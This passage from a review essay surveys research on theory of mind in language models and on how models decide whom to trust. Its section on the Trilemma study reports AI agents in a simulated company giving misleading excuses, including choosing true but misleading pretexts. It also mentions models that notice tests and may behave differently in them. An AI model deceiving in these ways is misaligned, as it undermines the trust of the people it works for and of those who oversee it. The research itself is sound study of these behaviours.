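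There is also some evidence of a general bias. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from a test that mixes false-belief questions with questions about characters whose beliefs are true. OpenAI's o1-preview got every false-belief question right but only 36 per cent of the true-belief ones, while GPT-4o got 38.5 per cent of the false-belief questions right and 80.5 per cent of the true-belief ones. If they judged blame in the same way, o1-preview would excuse people too often and GPT-4o too rarely. A faulty answer key may explain part of the difference. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked an earlier version of the test with an exact solver. Its answers matched the published ones on all the questions classed as needing theory of mind, but on only 68 per cent of the others.

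### Matching the answer and matching the computation

Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement arises because saying that a model "has" theory of mind can mean either that it gives the same answers as people or that it reaches them by the same kind of computation. They compare this with multiplication. A program that looks up products in a stored table gives the right answers without multiplying. Adding the products it misses to the table improves its score but doesn't change its method. Something similar can happen when a company trains a model on the examples that exposed its failures, which Hu and colleagues call "training away" a test.

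Shortcuts can also come from general knowledge. Suppose Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model might predict that Anne will look in the kitchen without tracking her beliefs, only because it has learned that forks are usually in kitchens.

Most of the evidence for theory of mind in language models concerns the answers they give, while most of the evidence against it concerns how they compute those answers, so the two can be consistent. Hu and colleagues prefer to test the computation, and recommend changing one link between what someone sees, believes, wants and does, then checking whether the model's prediction changes as it should.

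A model can answer a question about someone's beliefs correctly and still misrepresent what else they believe. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model correctly predicts that Bob will look in the box. But its list of everyone's beliefs includes that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the basket. Bob didn't see the move, so he has no reason to think that.

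Bawatneh and colleagues had models list the beliefs of everyone in 895 short social stories. The best model scored 61.63 per cent on a measure that penalises both missing and invented beliefs. Models did better, scoring up to 85.95 per cent, when classifying beliefs already listed for them. They had particular trouble telling private facts from shared ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the benchmark's reference lists, and the researchers had checked it against human annotations of only 21 stories, so some of the apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements. The result still matters for blame, because asking only where Bob will look would miss a mistake about what Bob thinks Alice knows.

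### Predicting people and adapting to them

In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them. In people the two usually go together. To test whether they do in language models, the researchers had eight models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who always made the same move.

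The models predicted the opponent's next move correctly 92 to 97 per cent of the time, but most of them still played about as if they were choosing their own moves at random. A win was worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so a perfect player would average 1 point a round and a random one 0. The largest Llama 2 model averaged 0.97 points less than a perfect player. Acting on its own predictions would have cut that gap to 0.05. A simple program that learned from the opponent's past moves fell 0.08 short.

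A machine with this gap between knowing and doing might correctly infer that an informant is lying and follow the tip anyway. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the gap as a serious criticism of the usual tests. But the models Riemer and colleagues used in this experiment are several generations old, and there is evidence that the gap has narrowed.

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used a game in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to what the employee seemed to expect. GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5 points a round as the employee. When the researchers had it predict the employer's choice and then play the best reply, it averaged 27.8, which was not significantly different from the human average. GPT-5,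 which reasons before answering, also matched people without being told to make a prediction.

Sohail and colleagues used a version of rock, paper, scissors with opponents at three levels of sophistication. GPT-5 adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned to suit each opponent, and did better than the human players. The researchers inferred how far ahead it reasoned by fitting mathematical models of different strategies to its moves. This comes closer to testing the computation than counting wins would, but it is still indirect, since different computations can lead to the same moves.

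Working out what a partner doesn't know seems to be harder. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, had pairs of language models try to choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. Each model played a person with a particular job. Suppose one is a chef, the other is a surgeon, and the words are "recipe", "scalpel", "knife" and "time". The best choice depends on what each knows about the other:

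- If both know both jobs, they should choose "knife", which suits both.
- If the chef knows that the partner is a surgeon, but the surgeon knows nothing about the chef, they should choose "scalpel". The chef has to allow for the surgeon's ignorance, and the surgeon has to expect the chef to do so.
- If neither knows the other's job, they should choose "time", since any other choice depends on information the partner lacks.

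Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded nearly every time in the first two conditions. Most of the other models, largely small open-weight ones, succeeded in about 20 to 30 per cent of games in the second condition. In the third, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless the prompt told it to think about what its partner knew. A common mistake was to treat private knowledge as shared. In a hospital, a machine that did this could blame a nurse for ignoring a warning that only the pharmacy had seen.

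Riemer and colleagues define the ability to model other minds by the problem it solves, so they don't think it matters whether a model that adapts well contains an explicit model of those minds. That is reasonable for a game or a household robot, where people can see whether it works, but less satisfactory for a machine acting as a judge. Nobody can directly check what the nurse believed, so confidence in the verdict has to come partly from how the machine reached it.

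### Acting to change what someone believes

A more demanding test is to have a model create beliefs in others. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, gave six models goals such as making one character believe that an object is in a room when it isn't. The models could only move objects, change them, and send characters in and out of rooms, so they couldn't persuade anyone by talking. To give Sally a false belief about where a ball is, for example, a model has to let her see the ball in one place, send her away and then move it. Some goals concerned second-order beliefs, and some combined two or three sets of beliefs that all had to hold at the end.

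There were 600 tasks, and GPT-5 completed about 80 per cent of them. It was the only model to beat the human group, which consisted of 40 people recruited online who had passed two simple practice tasks. For each task the researchers also wrote a story in which the same beliefs came about, and asked the models questions about it. A model passed only if it answered every question correctly. In the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, the stronger models passed at these rates:

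| Model | Answering questions about the beliefs | Producing the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |

GPT-5 was by far the best of the four at acting, although it was the worst at answering questions. In 74 tasks it produced the required beliefs but got at least one of the questions about them wrong. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may make them better at tasks that require acting. Whatever the reason, neither a high nor a low score on written questions reliably predicts how well a model handles beliefs in practice.

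These results are some of the best evidence against the simplest kind of shortcut. A plan for giving someone a false belief has to arrange what that person sees over several steps, which a stock answer about boxes and labels won't do. Slater and colleagues caution that success doesn't show that the models work as people do, and that other shortcuts remain possible.

They also set each goal in five places: a government building, a hospital, a hotel, a military base and a wedding reception. The logic was the same in all five, so the setting shouldn't have mattered. GPT-5's success rate had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points across the settings, compared with about 1 for people. This could mean GPT-5 relies more than people do on associations with particular words. But each setting had only 120 tasks, so chance could account for much of the variation.

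Joe Needham and others reported in 2025 that language models can often tell when they are being tested. Models may therefore behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Slater and colleagues saw no sign that recognising a test affected behaviour in their tasks, but they acknowledge the risk, especially for tests that look artificial.

### How many beliefs a question really requires

You et al. argue that many questions about higher-order beliefs are much easier than they look. These questions seem harder to answer from memorised stories, because they can nest beliefs more deeply than most stories do. For example, "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" has four levels of belief. But if all four people watched the cake's last move together, and each knew the others were watching, a model can ignore the names and answer with the place the cake was moved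 to.

You and colleagues therefore define a question's effective order. They take each opening part of the chain of beliefs ("Amy thinks", "Amy thinks Ben thinks", and so on) and find the latest event that settles it. The effective order is the number of different events they find.

For example, suppose Maxi's mother watched him put the chocolate in the cupboard and later moved it to the drawer while he was out. Where does she think he thinks it is? Her own belief depends on the move, and her belief about Maxi's belief depends on having seen him put the chocolate away, so two events are involved and the effective order is 2. If Maxi had stood beside her while she moved it, the move would settle both beliefs and the effective order would be 1, even though the question would be worded the same.

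Hi-ToM, a well-known test of higher-order beliefs, has 120 fourth-order questions. You et al. found that only three (2.5 per cent) have an effective order of 4. The other 117 involve fewer than four events, and 89 involve at most two. This is usually because characters witnessed the same event or one of them was away while nothing relevant changed. Sometimes a character tells others where the object is, which settles several levels at once. In 85 per cent of the fourth-order questions, the right answer was also the object's real location or the answer to a question with fewer levels. A model can therefore score well even if it fails to track what each character believes.

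You and colleagues then wrote 1,000 questions in which every level depends on a different event. The stories include deception, misperception, secret observation and news that arrives late. The models had to answer in their own words. These are the percentages they got right when the researchers did not switch on extended thinking, along with the results of a small study of 20 people:

| | 1st order | 2nd order | 3rd order | 4th order | 5th order |
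|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| People | 58.3 | 31.7 | 58.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 |

The small rise in accuracy at fifth order for two of the models may only reflect how the stories are built. The deepest belief depends on one of the earliest events, so a model that names an early location may be right.

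People averaged about 9 per cent on fourth- and fifth-order questions combined. They saw only three of the stories and couldn't reread them while answering, whereas the models had access to the text, so the comparison doesn't show that models are better at these questions. The results do suggest that people use shortcuts too, because participants got 41.7 per cent right on fourth-order questions that allowed a simpler route to the answer, compared with 6.7 per cent on those that didn't.

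Extended thinking raised the four models' average score from 20.0 to 60.5 per cent at fourth order and from 21.9 to 57.9 per cent at fifth. The low scores in the table therefore measure what the models do when they answer straight away, which is not how we would want a machine to judge a serious case.

The form of the question also matters. When You and colleagues offered seven possible answers, Claude Opus 5.5's score on the written stories rose from 35.2 to 89.2 per cent, while GPT-6 Sol's stayed at about 55. The wrong options included places mentioned in the story, so they weren't absurd. Claude Opus 5.5 may have been able to work out more than its open-ended answers showed, or it may have been good at eliminating options. The score alone can't show which explanation is right, and people investigating a real case have no list of answers to choose from.

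You and colleagues also divided the work between a language model and an ordinary program. The model reads the story once and records each event, including who saw it and who knew that they saw it. The program then searches the records for the event that settles each level of belief. With extended thinking on, this raised the averages to 83.2 per cent at fourth order and 85.8 at fifth. When the researchers supplied correct records for a set of 90 questions, the program answered them all correctly, so the remaining errors on those questions came from how the models had recorded who knew what. This arrangement could also help with judgments of blame, because a lawyer could read the records and dispute one of them.

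### Inside the models

Behaviour alone can't settle whether a model uses a shortcut, so some researchers have studied models' internal activity. A language model represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, which it revises in a series of layers. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied how three openly available models answer questions about very short stories. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. If neither can see what the other does, Carla believes the cup contains coffee, and the right answer about her belief regarding the bottle is "unknown". In Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, the answer about the cup comes about like this:

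1. In layers 20 to 34, the model marks each character and container with its place in the story. Bob and the bottle are first, and Carla and the cup are second.
2. By layers 33 to 38, the word for each drink carries the marks of its character and container, plus a mark of its own. "Coffee" now carries the information "second character, second container, second drink".
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, and the model copies their marks to the last word of the prompt. It uses them to find the drink with the same marks, and retrieves that drink's own mark, "second drink".
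4. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses "second drink" to find the word itself, and retrieves "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. It uses a pointer, which, as in programming, stores where to find something instead of the thing itself.

To test this account, the researchers ran a model on two stories and copied part of its internal activity from the second run into the first. In the second story, Carla comes first and the drinks are new, so the right answer is "tea". When they copied the activity at the last word from layers after 56, the model answered the first story's question with "tea", so it had evidently retrieved the word by then. When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer".

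"Beer" is the wrong answer in both stories, but it is the first drink in the first story, and the right answer in the second story is also the first drink. The copied activity must therefore have represented something like "first drink", which the model then looked up in the story it was given. A loose association between Carla and tea could not easily explain this result. The researchers tested the other steps in similar ways, using 80 pairs of stories for each experiment.

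If a story states that Carla can see what Bob does, the model uses a further lookback. It creates a mark for the relation between the two characters at the sentence that describes it. At later words, the model uses that mark to retrieve information about Bob, which it then uses to answer questions about Carla. The researchers changed the answer about the bottle from "unknown" to the drink by copying activity from a story in which she could see Bob. In layers 24 to 31, this worked only if they replaced the activity both at the sentence about seeing and at the question, as one would expect if the model was using one to look up the other. Because each story had only two characters, the researchers couldn't establish exactly what information about Bob the model retrieves.

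Prakash et al. used only stories that the models answered correctly. You et al. also studied errors, in two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. On questions with four nested levels of belief, 75 per cent of Gemma's wrong answers and 50 per cent of Qwen's were the right answer to a question with fewer levels. The researchers then hid one paragraph of the story at a time from the model. When the model had answered correctly, hiding the paragraph with the deciding event typically made that answer more than 100,000 times less probable. When it had answered a simpler question instead, hiding that paragraph had little effect. The paragraph that mattered most was usually the one that settled the simpler question, so the models were using evidence from the story, but about the wrong person's view of it.

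### Belief or bookkeeping

Another group, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), reported attention heads that seem to specialise in beliefs. In *Mechanist*, they describe a system of AI agents that plans and runs experiments on other AI models. It investigated cases such as a prompt stating that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. A model should answer "Los Angeles" when asked what James believes and "New Jersey" when asked where the final is.

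In Pythia-1B, a small open model, switching off a single attention head reduced accuracy on James's belief from 0.86 to 0.34, while accuracy on the fact stayed at 0.71. Switching off a different group of heads reduced accuracy on the fact from 0.78 to 0.21, and accuracy on James's belief rose to 1.00. Switching off random heads had little effect. The model developed the ability to report James's belief by training step 2,000 of 143,000, and the ability to retain the fact later.

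"Belief heads" is too strong a name for these, because the prompt states what James believes and the model doesn't have to infer it from anything he saw or did. A head that copied the city from the prompt would be enough to produce the right answer. Copying would also explain why performance on James's belief became perfect once the heads that supply the true answer were turned off. The belief heads do help keep a person's belief separate from the facts, which is necessary for judging blame, but they are not evidence that the model can work out what someone believes.

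The lookbacks raise a similar doubt, because in the stories where Bob and Carla can't see each other, what Carla believes the cup contains is also what she put in it. Prakash and colleagues relate their findings to earlier work on how language models keep track of objects and their properties, which found similar marks for order and position. They also suggest that lookbacks play a basic part in how models reason about any text. Models could presumably use the same mechanism to answer a question about which parcel is on which shelf, which doesn't involve anyone's beliefs.

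The lookback for seeing is a better candidate for something specific to minds, because it changes what the model attributes to Carla but not what is in the bottle. Still, the story has to state who can see whom, whereas Baker and colleagues' food-truck model computed from the layout what the student could see. The lookback experiments don't involve desires or use actions as evidence of beliefs.

A defender of language models can fairly reply that any system for tracking beliefs needs some mechanism, and that keeping separate records of what each person knows is a large part of tracking beliefs. In the lookback experiments, changing the record changed the model's answer, which is good evidence against the crudest sceptical view, that a model merely recognises a familiar story and repeats the usual ending. A probe alone gives weaker evidence than these interventions because it shows only that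 the information is present, whether it concerns belief or, as in later studies of blame, intention and obligation.

The models probably have a general mechanism for keeping track of information, which they can use to track beliefs but use unreliably when the story is complicated or resembles a well-known test. The lookbacks aren't evidence about whether the models also have a theory of how beliefs and desires produce actions. The mechanism would still be useful for judging blame, because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula depends on what an agent thought was possible. But the formula also depends on how probable the agent thought each possibility was, and the short stories used to find the lookbacks contain only people who know something and people who don't.

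### The orders of belief that trust and blame need

Most judgments of blame depend on first-order beliefs, such as Grace's belief about the powder or the nurse's about the bottle. Judgments of honesty often depend on second-order beliefs, as does judging the pharmacist who thought the nurse knew about the swap.

A double bluff involves third-order beliefs. Suppose a suspect tells the truth, hoping that a detective will take it for a lie. The suspect believes that the detective will believe that the suspect believes something else. It is hard to think of everyday cases that go much further. Bawatneh and colleagues' annotators found no reliable evidence of beliefs beyond the third order in stories about hints, persuasion and social blunders.

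So the low scores at fourth and fifth order matter less for judging trust or blame than the scores at first and second, which are mixed. Slater and colleagues found that the newer models did about as well on second-order goals as on first-order ones, and nearly all the models de Haan and colleagues tested got the standard second-order stories right. But on the harder stories from You and colleagues, the four models averaged 73.5 per cent at first order and 44.6 per cent at second when they answered straight away. Telling them to reason step by step raised the averages on the written stories to 90.3 and 62.0 per cent. You and colleagues report results with extended thinking only for the fourth and fifth orders. The models did about as well there as they did at second order with step-by-step prompting, so extended thinking would probably raise the second-order scores too.

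An error about what one person thinks another knows can completely change a verdict. If a machine loses track of what the pharmacist thought the nurse knew, it may mistake a pharmacist who wrongly believed the ward had read the notice for one who knew it hadn't and didn't bother to telephone.

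## How language models decide whom to trust

Tracking what someone knows helps with trust only if it affects the decision to rely on them, but the models that Riemer and colleagues tested mostly didn't act on their own predictions about an opponent. Researchers who study whom language models trust therefore describe a person, or show what that person has done, and ask the model how much money or responsibility to hand over. The experiments differ in how much the model has to infer. If the description calls an applicant honest and caring, the model doesn't have to work out anything about the applicant's mind.

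### Competence, benevolence and integrity

A common starting point is an account of trust that the management researchers Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman published in 1995. On this account, how trustworthy someone seems depends on three qualities:

- **Competence:** they have the skills the task requires.
- **Benevolence:** they wish the truster well, apart from anything they stand to gain.
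- **Integrity:** they keep to principles that the truster accepts.

Parents choosing a babysitter might ask whether she knows what to do if the child chokes, whether she is fond of the child, and whether she would admit to breaking a vase. Castelfranchi and Falcone would put the last two questions, which are about benevolence and integrity, under intention, but it helps to separate them because they can have different answers. A sitter who adores the child may lie about how late she let him stay up, and one who follows every instruction may not care about him. Integrity is also a better guide to how a sitter would treat another family, since benevolence is directed at particular people.

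Mayer and his co-authors distinguish all three from the truster's propensity to trust, which is a general willingness to rely on people. Two parents could agree about a sitter's qualities and still disagree about leaving her alone with the child.

### Loans and babysitters

In *A closer look at how large language models trust humans*, Lerman and Dover (2025) applied this account to five language models and compared them with about 1,000 people. Their five scenarios included deciding how much to lend an applicant and how many hours to leave a child with a babysitter. They varied the competence, benevolence and integrity of the person described, as well as the person's age, religion and gender.

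In most cases, the three traits strongly predicted how much a model would entrust to someone, and the overall pattern resembled that of humans. Models differed from one another, and even versions of Google's Gemini differed depending on the scenario. *The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People*, published by the researchers' own Hebrew University, describes the models' judgments as structured like human ones but more rigid and less nuanced.

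Models and people differed most over benevolence, possibly because it is the only one of the three traits that depends on who is doing the trusting. Parents can ask whether a sitter cares about their own child, but a model has to answer on behalf of a parent it knows almost nothing about.

Some models' decisions also depended on the person's age, religion or gender, especially when money was involved. This is evidence that the models were not only estimating the three traits. If a description already makes clear that an applicant is able, well-meaning and honest, the applicant's religion should add very little information. A lender who still considers it either doubts the description more for some applicants than for others or uses religion directly.

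The experiment shows which information affects a model's decisions, but it doesn't show that a model can discover someone's character. Lerman and Dover wrote the descriptions to convey the traits, so a model only had to recognise them. They also had the models rate the traits in the same conversation as the decision, so whichever answer came first could have influenced the other. For example, a model that had just refused a loan might rate the applicant's integrity lower to match that decision.

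A harder version would describe only conduct, and the meaning of that conduct would depend on the circumstances. Suppose a sitter brings a child home two hours late without calling. In one case she lost track of time at a friend's house, and in another she was in a hospital waiting room with the child and a dead phone. If the model is inferring benevolence, its estimate should fall in the first case and perhaps rise in the second, although neither description contains a word such as "caring" or "selfish".

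### The trust game

Economists measure trust with investment games like the one Tsoi and Young describe. One player, the truster, sends money to a second player, who receives triple the amount and decides how much to return. In studies of language models, the truster usually starts with $10. If the truster sends $4, the second player receives $12. If the second player then returns $5, the truster finishes with $11 and the second player with $7. The truster comes out ahead only if the second player returns more than a third of the money received.

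According to *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), Xie and colleagues had language models play this game in 2024 as 53 invented people, whose descriptions a language model had written. Because a model might send money at random, they also checked whether its written reasoning contained beliefs, desires and intentions that matched the amount it sent. They concluded that the models generally did show trust. *The AI in the Mirror* objects that such reasoning is an unreliable guide to why a model acts, because other research has found that it often doesn't reflect how the model reached its decision.

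The first move is also limited in what it can reveal, because in a single game the truster has seen nothing the second player has done. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) uses the same game with role-playing models and points out that the truster's choice depends solely on the persona the researchers assigned. This is useful for studying personas, but it gives the model no particular mind to read. A model playing a cautious accountant may send $3 because cautious accountants do that in stories.

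A first move can show how a model expects strangers in general to behave. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) measures this expectation in 20 models with a method called iterated learning. The model is given what players received and returned in five earlier exchanges and predicts another, and its predictions then serve as examples for the next round. After enough rounds, the original examples no longer affect the predictions, which settle on the model's initial expectations. These expectations also predicted how the models behaved when they played the game.

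The amount sent can reflect generosity as well as trust, because a player might send money without expecting any back. Researchers can check for this with the dictator game, a version in which the second player can't return anything. There is a separate dispute over whether the model can really trust anyone when it has no use for the dollars and so has nothing to lose.

### The same record from a person and from a machine

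*Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) came closer to separating judgments about people from reactions to a record. The researchers first changed what the open model Qwen3-32B expected of people by training copies of it on thousands of invented news articles, research papers and forum posts about how people use AI chatbots. One copy's training documents described users as mostly wanting to help others, and another's described them as mostly wanting to exploit others. The documents covered the same tasks and settings, so the main difference was the users' motives. The researchers repeated the training three times for each version.

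In the trust game, each copy saw ten earlier exchanges in which the other player had returned either a lot or very little. In some games the other player chose how much to return. In others a random device chose, with the same amounts in its record, and the other player kept the rest. These are the average amounts the two copies sent, out of $10:

| Who decides the return | Record | Copy trained on helpful users | Copy trained on exploitative users |
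|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Generous | $8.6 | $7.3 |
| A user of AI assistants | Generous | $8.6 | $3.7 |
| A random device | Generous | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| A person | Exploitative | $4.3 | $0.1 |
| A random device | Exploitative | $5.4 | $7.2 |

The suspicious copy sent almost nothing to a person with an exploitative record but most of its money to a device with the same record. A program that only tallied past returns would have sent both the same amount, so the copy was reacting to the fact that a person had made the choices, as well as to their results. It sent a user of AI assistants about half what it sent to a person with an identical record, which fits what it had read about such users.

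This still falls short of inferring an intention. Sending $7.2 to a device that has hardly ever returned anything is a bad bet. The copy may have treated a random device's past returns as no guide to future ones, or treated the other player keeping the money as an acceptable outcome. Its distrust of people could also come directly from the word "person", which its training had associated with exploitation. When the researchers repeated the experiment with another open model, OLMo, the suspicious copy again sent more to the device than to the person ($3.5 against $1.5). But the trusting copy sent the device even more ($6.5), so the reversal in the table's last row didn't recur.

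Other results are hard to explain if the copies were weighing evidence about the other player. After three exploitative exchanges both copies sent nothing, but after ten the trusting copy sent $4.3. More evidence of exploitation should not have made it more willing to send money. The suspicious copy also didn't trust a player it had judged trustworthy, a user of AI assistants who had a generous record. It expected to get about $15 back if it sent everything, about the same as the trusting copy expected, but it sent only $3.7.

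Kumar and colleagues also tested the copies on ordinary requests for help, which gave better evidence of inference. Before some requests that could serve a good or a bad purpose, a model saw five earlier requests from the same fictional user that pointed to either a helpful or an exploitative aim. An exploitative history made the copies with other training 26 to 29 percentage points more likely to attribute a bad intention to the user. The model had to infer the user's aim from those earlier requests, which is closer to inverse planning than reading a label is.

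The suspicious copy showed no such change, but it had almost no room for one, because it already attributed bad intentions to users in 99 per cent of these requests. It also did so in 78 per cent of harmless requests. Despite this suspicion, it gave more help with malicious requests than the original model did.

A language model's first impressions can come from text about people it has never dealt with, whereas Pepper, the robot that learned whose tips to follow, formed its first impression of a stranger from its memories of other people. When documents about exploitative users made up 1 per cent of the training text, one model endorsed claims that users are exploitative 64 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent after training on ordinary web text alone. An honest user of such a model would start at a disadvantage because of what others had written about users.

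### A test that a tally would fail

Comparing a person with a device changes who made the choices. A more direct test of mind-reading would use two trust-game players with identical records, like the lying and misinformed informants. Suppose each player has received $30 ten times and returned $3 every time. The first knew how much had arrived and kept the rest. The second had a faulty screen that showed $6, so she thought she was returning half. The screen now works, and the model has $10 to send.

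If each player keeps returning the same share of what they believe they have, the first will return $3 and the second $15. A model that infers the players' intentions should therefore send more to the second, while one that reacts only to the record should send both the same amount.

A model might pass this test by being lenient whenever a story mentions a misunderstanding, so the design also needs a case where the mistake made someone look more generous than they were. A third player returned $15 out of $30 each time, but her screen showed $60, so she thought she was giving back only a quarter. With the screen repaired, she would return $7.50, and a model that sent her $10 would lose money despite her excellent record. To succeed in all three cases, a model has to interpret each player's past choices in light of what that player believed. The descriptions of the players should avoid words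 like "fair" and "greedy", and the researchers should vary the amounts and the cause of the mistake so that the model can't rely on a familiar story.

### What models report and what they do

A model's answers about how much it trusts people can be a misleading guide to its decisions. Plebe (2026), in *Propensity to trust in Large Language Models*, gave 19 models a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure people's general willingness to trust. All of them scored as highly trusting, probably because companies train models to be agreeable. But the models differed a great deal in simulated situations where they had to decide whether to entrust a task to someone.

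GPT-4o-mini adjusted its decisions to signs of the other party's competence, whereas Llama-2-7B delegated at much the same rate regardless. Plebe found that models used such signs better when they had a memory designed for the task. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-2-7B are old and small by current standards, but the distinction between using these signs and ignoring them applies to any model. A model that always delegates will look trusting in both questionnaires and simulations, so testing whether it uses information about the other party requires changing that party's conduct.

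Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, studied trust between two copies of the same model, using GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3. They tried to build trust in several ways. In some conversations, one copy made friendly small talk with the other for three turns. In others, the researchers supplied a ready-made friendly exchange, or told the second copy in its instructions that the two had worked together for a long time.

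They then measured trust in three ways. They asked the second copy 18 questions from a scale designed for couples and other close relationships, such as whether it had found its partner dependable. They offered it investments like those in the trust game. Finally, they checked whether it changed an answer when its partner argued against it.

Across the experiments, the models' questionnaire answers had either little correlation with their behaviour or a strong negative one. GPT-4o and Gemini reported much more trust in their partner after a friendly conversation, while DeepSeek's answers barely changed. Every method of building trust made the models easier to persuade, even when the arguments stayed the same. In the investment games, the models cooperated readily, but mainly when the stakes were low and nothing had made them suspicious.

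Buyl and colleagues suspect that much of the reported trust is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell a partner what that partner seems to want to hear. Three turns of small talk contain almost no evidence of whether a partner is honest or competent, so the change in persuasion is probably a reaction to tone. Where the instructions described a long collaboration, the model just accepted the description. To test whether a model judges trustworthiness, the researchers could keep the small talk identical and vary the partner's past conduct, for example by letting the model discover that one friendly partner had earlier given it false figures. If the model judges trustworthiness, it should then be harder for that partner to persuade.

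### When agents doubt one another

In the experiments so far, the researchers decided what evidence the model would see. In *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026), the evidence arises from conversations between AI agents in a simulated company. Four employees each have a personal agent, and the agents must agree on who will do which task. Alice and Carol are data scientists, and one of them has to work with Bob. Both privately refuse because he has harassed them. Their agents have this information from private messages and are instructed to keep such things confidential. The agent chairing the discussion keeps asking for reasons.

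Many of the agents respond with misleading excuses. Each agent can read its own employee's messages but not the others', so it must judge from public statements and behaviour whether a colleague's agent is being honest. The researchers don't describe the other agent's character to it.

Taraz and colleagues used a separate language model to search the records of 82 discussions, including the agents' written reasoning, for moments when one agent came to doubt another. All of these discussions took place under the strictest confidentiality instruction. The search found 187 doubts, spread over 60 discussions. In about half of them the agent concluded that the other was being untruthful, and in the rest it only suspected so. These were common triggers:

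- The stated reason had an easy solution. A clash with one proposed meeting time, for instance, doesn't explain refusing a two-week task.
- The reason closely copied one that the doubting agent had given.
- An agent insisted that only one task would fit its employee's day.
- An agent said the manager would decide, after the manager had refused to.

The first trigger involves much the same reasoning as inverse planning. If the meeting time were the real obstacle, an agent that wanted the task would suggest another time. An outright refusal is more likely if the employee has some other reason to avoid the task. In one discussion, Carol's agent thought Alice's agent was exaggerating a scheduling problem and replied by listing the hours when Alice was free.

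In 62 of the 82 discussions, one data scientist's agent considered whether the other data scientist was secretly avoiding Bob too. One of Carol's agents wrote, "Maybe Alice also doesn't want to work with Bob!" These agents usually started from their own employee's secret and supposed the other woman might feel the same, which is how simulation theorists think people read minds. The method worked here because the researchers had given both women the same secret. It would have misled Carol's agents if Alice had simply preferred the other task.

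The chairing agent is a better test because it had no such secret to project onto others. It considered the same explanation in 19 discussions, after noticing that both data scientists refused the one task that involved Bob. It could rarely have learned this from what the agents disclosed, because under the strict instruction only 2 of 140 revealed that their employee wanted to avoid him.

How often the doubts were justified is harder to establish, because the model that searched the records had no information about who was telling the truth. In a largely overlapping set of discussions under the same instruction, about 69 per cent of Alice's and Carol's agents made false claims or gave misleading reasons. Of the 187 doubts, 134 concerned one of these two, so an agent that always distrusted both would often have been right. To measure discernment, some discussions would need a data scientist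 who has a real conflict that can't be moved and gives the same explanation as one who is making an excuse. An agent that can judge honesty should doubt the one making an excuse more often.

The doubts affected behaviour, which makes it less likely that the written reasoning was only for show. Agents expressed 62 per cent of their doubts publicly. In one discussion with a milder confidentiality instruction, Alice's agent first proposed that Carol work with Bob. It then reasoned that Carol might also be avoiding him, a plausible motive that nobody had mentioned, so it privately offered to go to the manager with her instead of pressing her again.

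The agents were more forgiving of themselves. In a related experiment, Alice's agent could accept a colleague's request for a 4 pm meeting and then use the meeting as an excuse. Taraz and colleagues examined 14 cases in which an agent presented the meeting as fixed. In 13, the agent reasoned that inventing a reason would be dishonest but that choosing a true, misleading one was acceptable. Agents that doubted a colleague counted this kind of pretext against the colleague. A machine that judges other people's honesty more strictly than its own side's would be a poor judge of disputes between them.

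### Rules about whom to trust

Developers make some of these decisions themselves. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, including towards the different parties they work for, which it calls principals. These are Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users of those products. An article in Lawfare describes this as a hierarchy in which Anthropic keeps ultimate authority, and criticizes it for giving too little detail about the consequences for developers and users.

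This kind of ranking depends on roles, so a model can follow an operator's ordinary instructions without first working out whether the operator is competent, benevolent or honest, just as a new nurse follows a ward manager's instructions without first assessing the manager's character. That makes the model's behaviour more predictable. It also gives the model some protection from the charm that worked on Buyl and colleagues' models, because being friendly doesn't give a stranger an operator's role. But a role is weak evidence of good intentions, since an operator can instruct a model to mislead its users, and a user can lie about who they are.

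Lies of this kind also raise a question about blame. Suppose a woman tells a model that she is a nurse, asks how much of a drug is dangerous, and uses the answer to poison a relative. Another user, who really is a nurse, enters a patient's weight in pounds where the model expects kilograms, and the patient gets too much of a drug. A rule that shifted responsibility to whoever supplied the false information would treat the two women alike. To distinguish them, a machine would have to work out which one knew her information was false.

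## Whether inferred beliefs and intentions drive language models' judgments of blame

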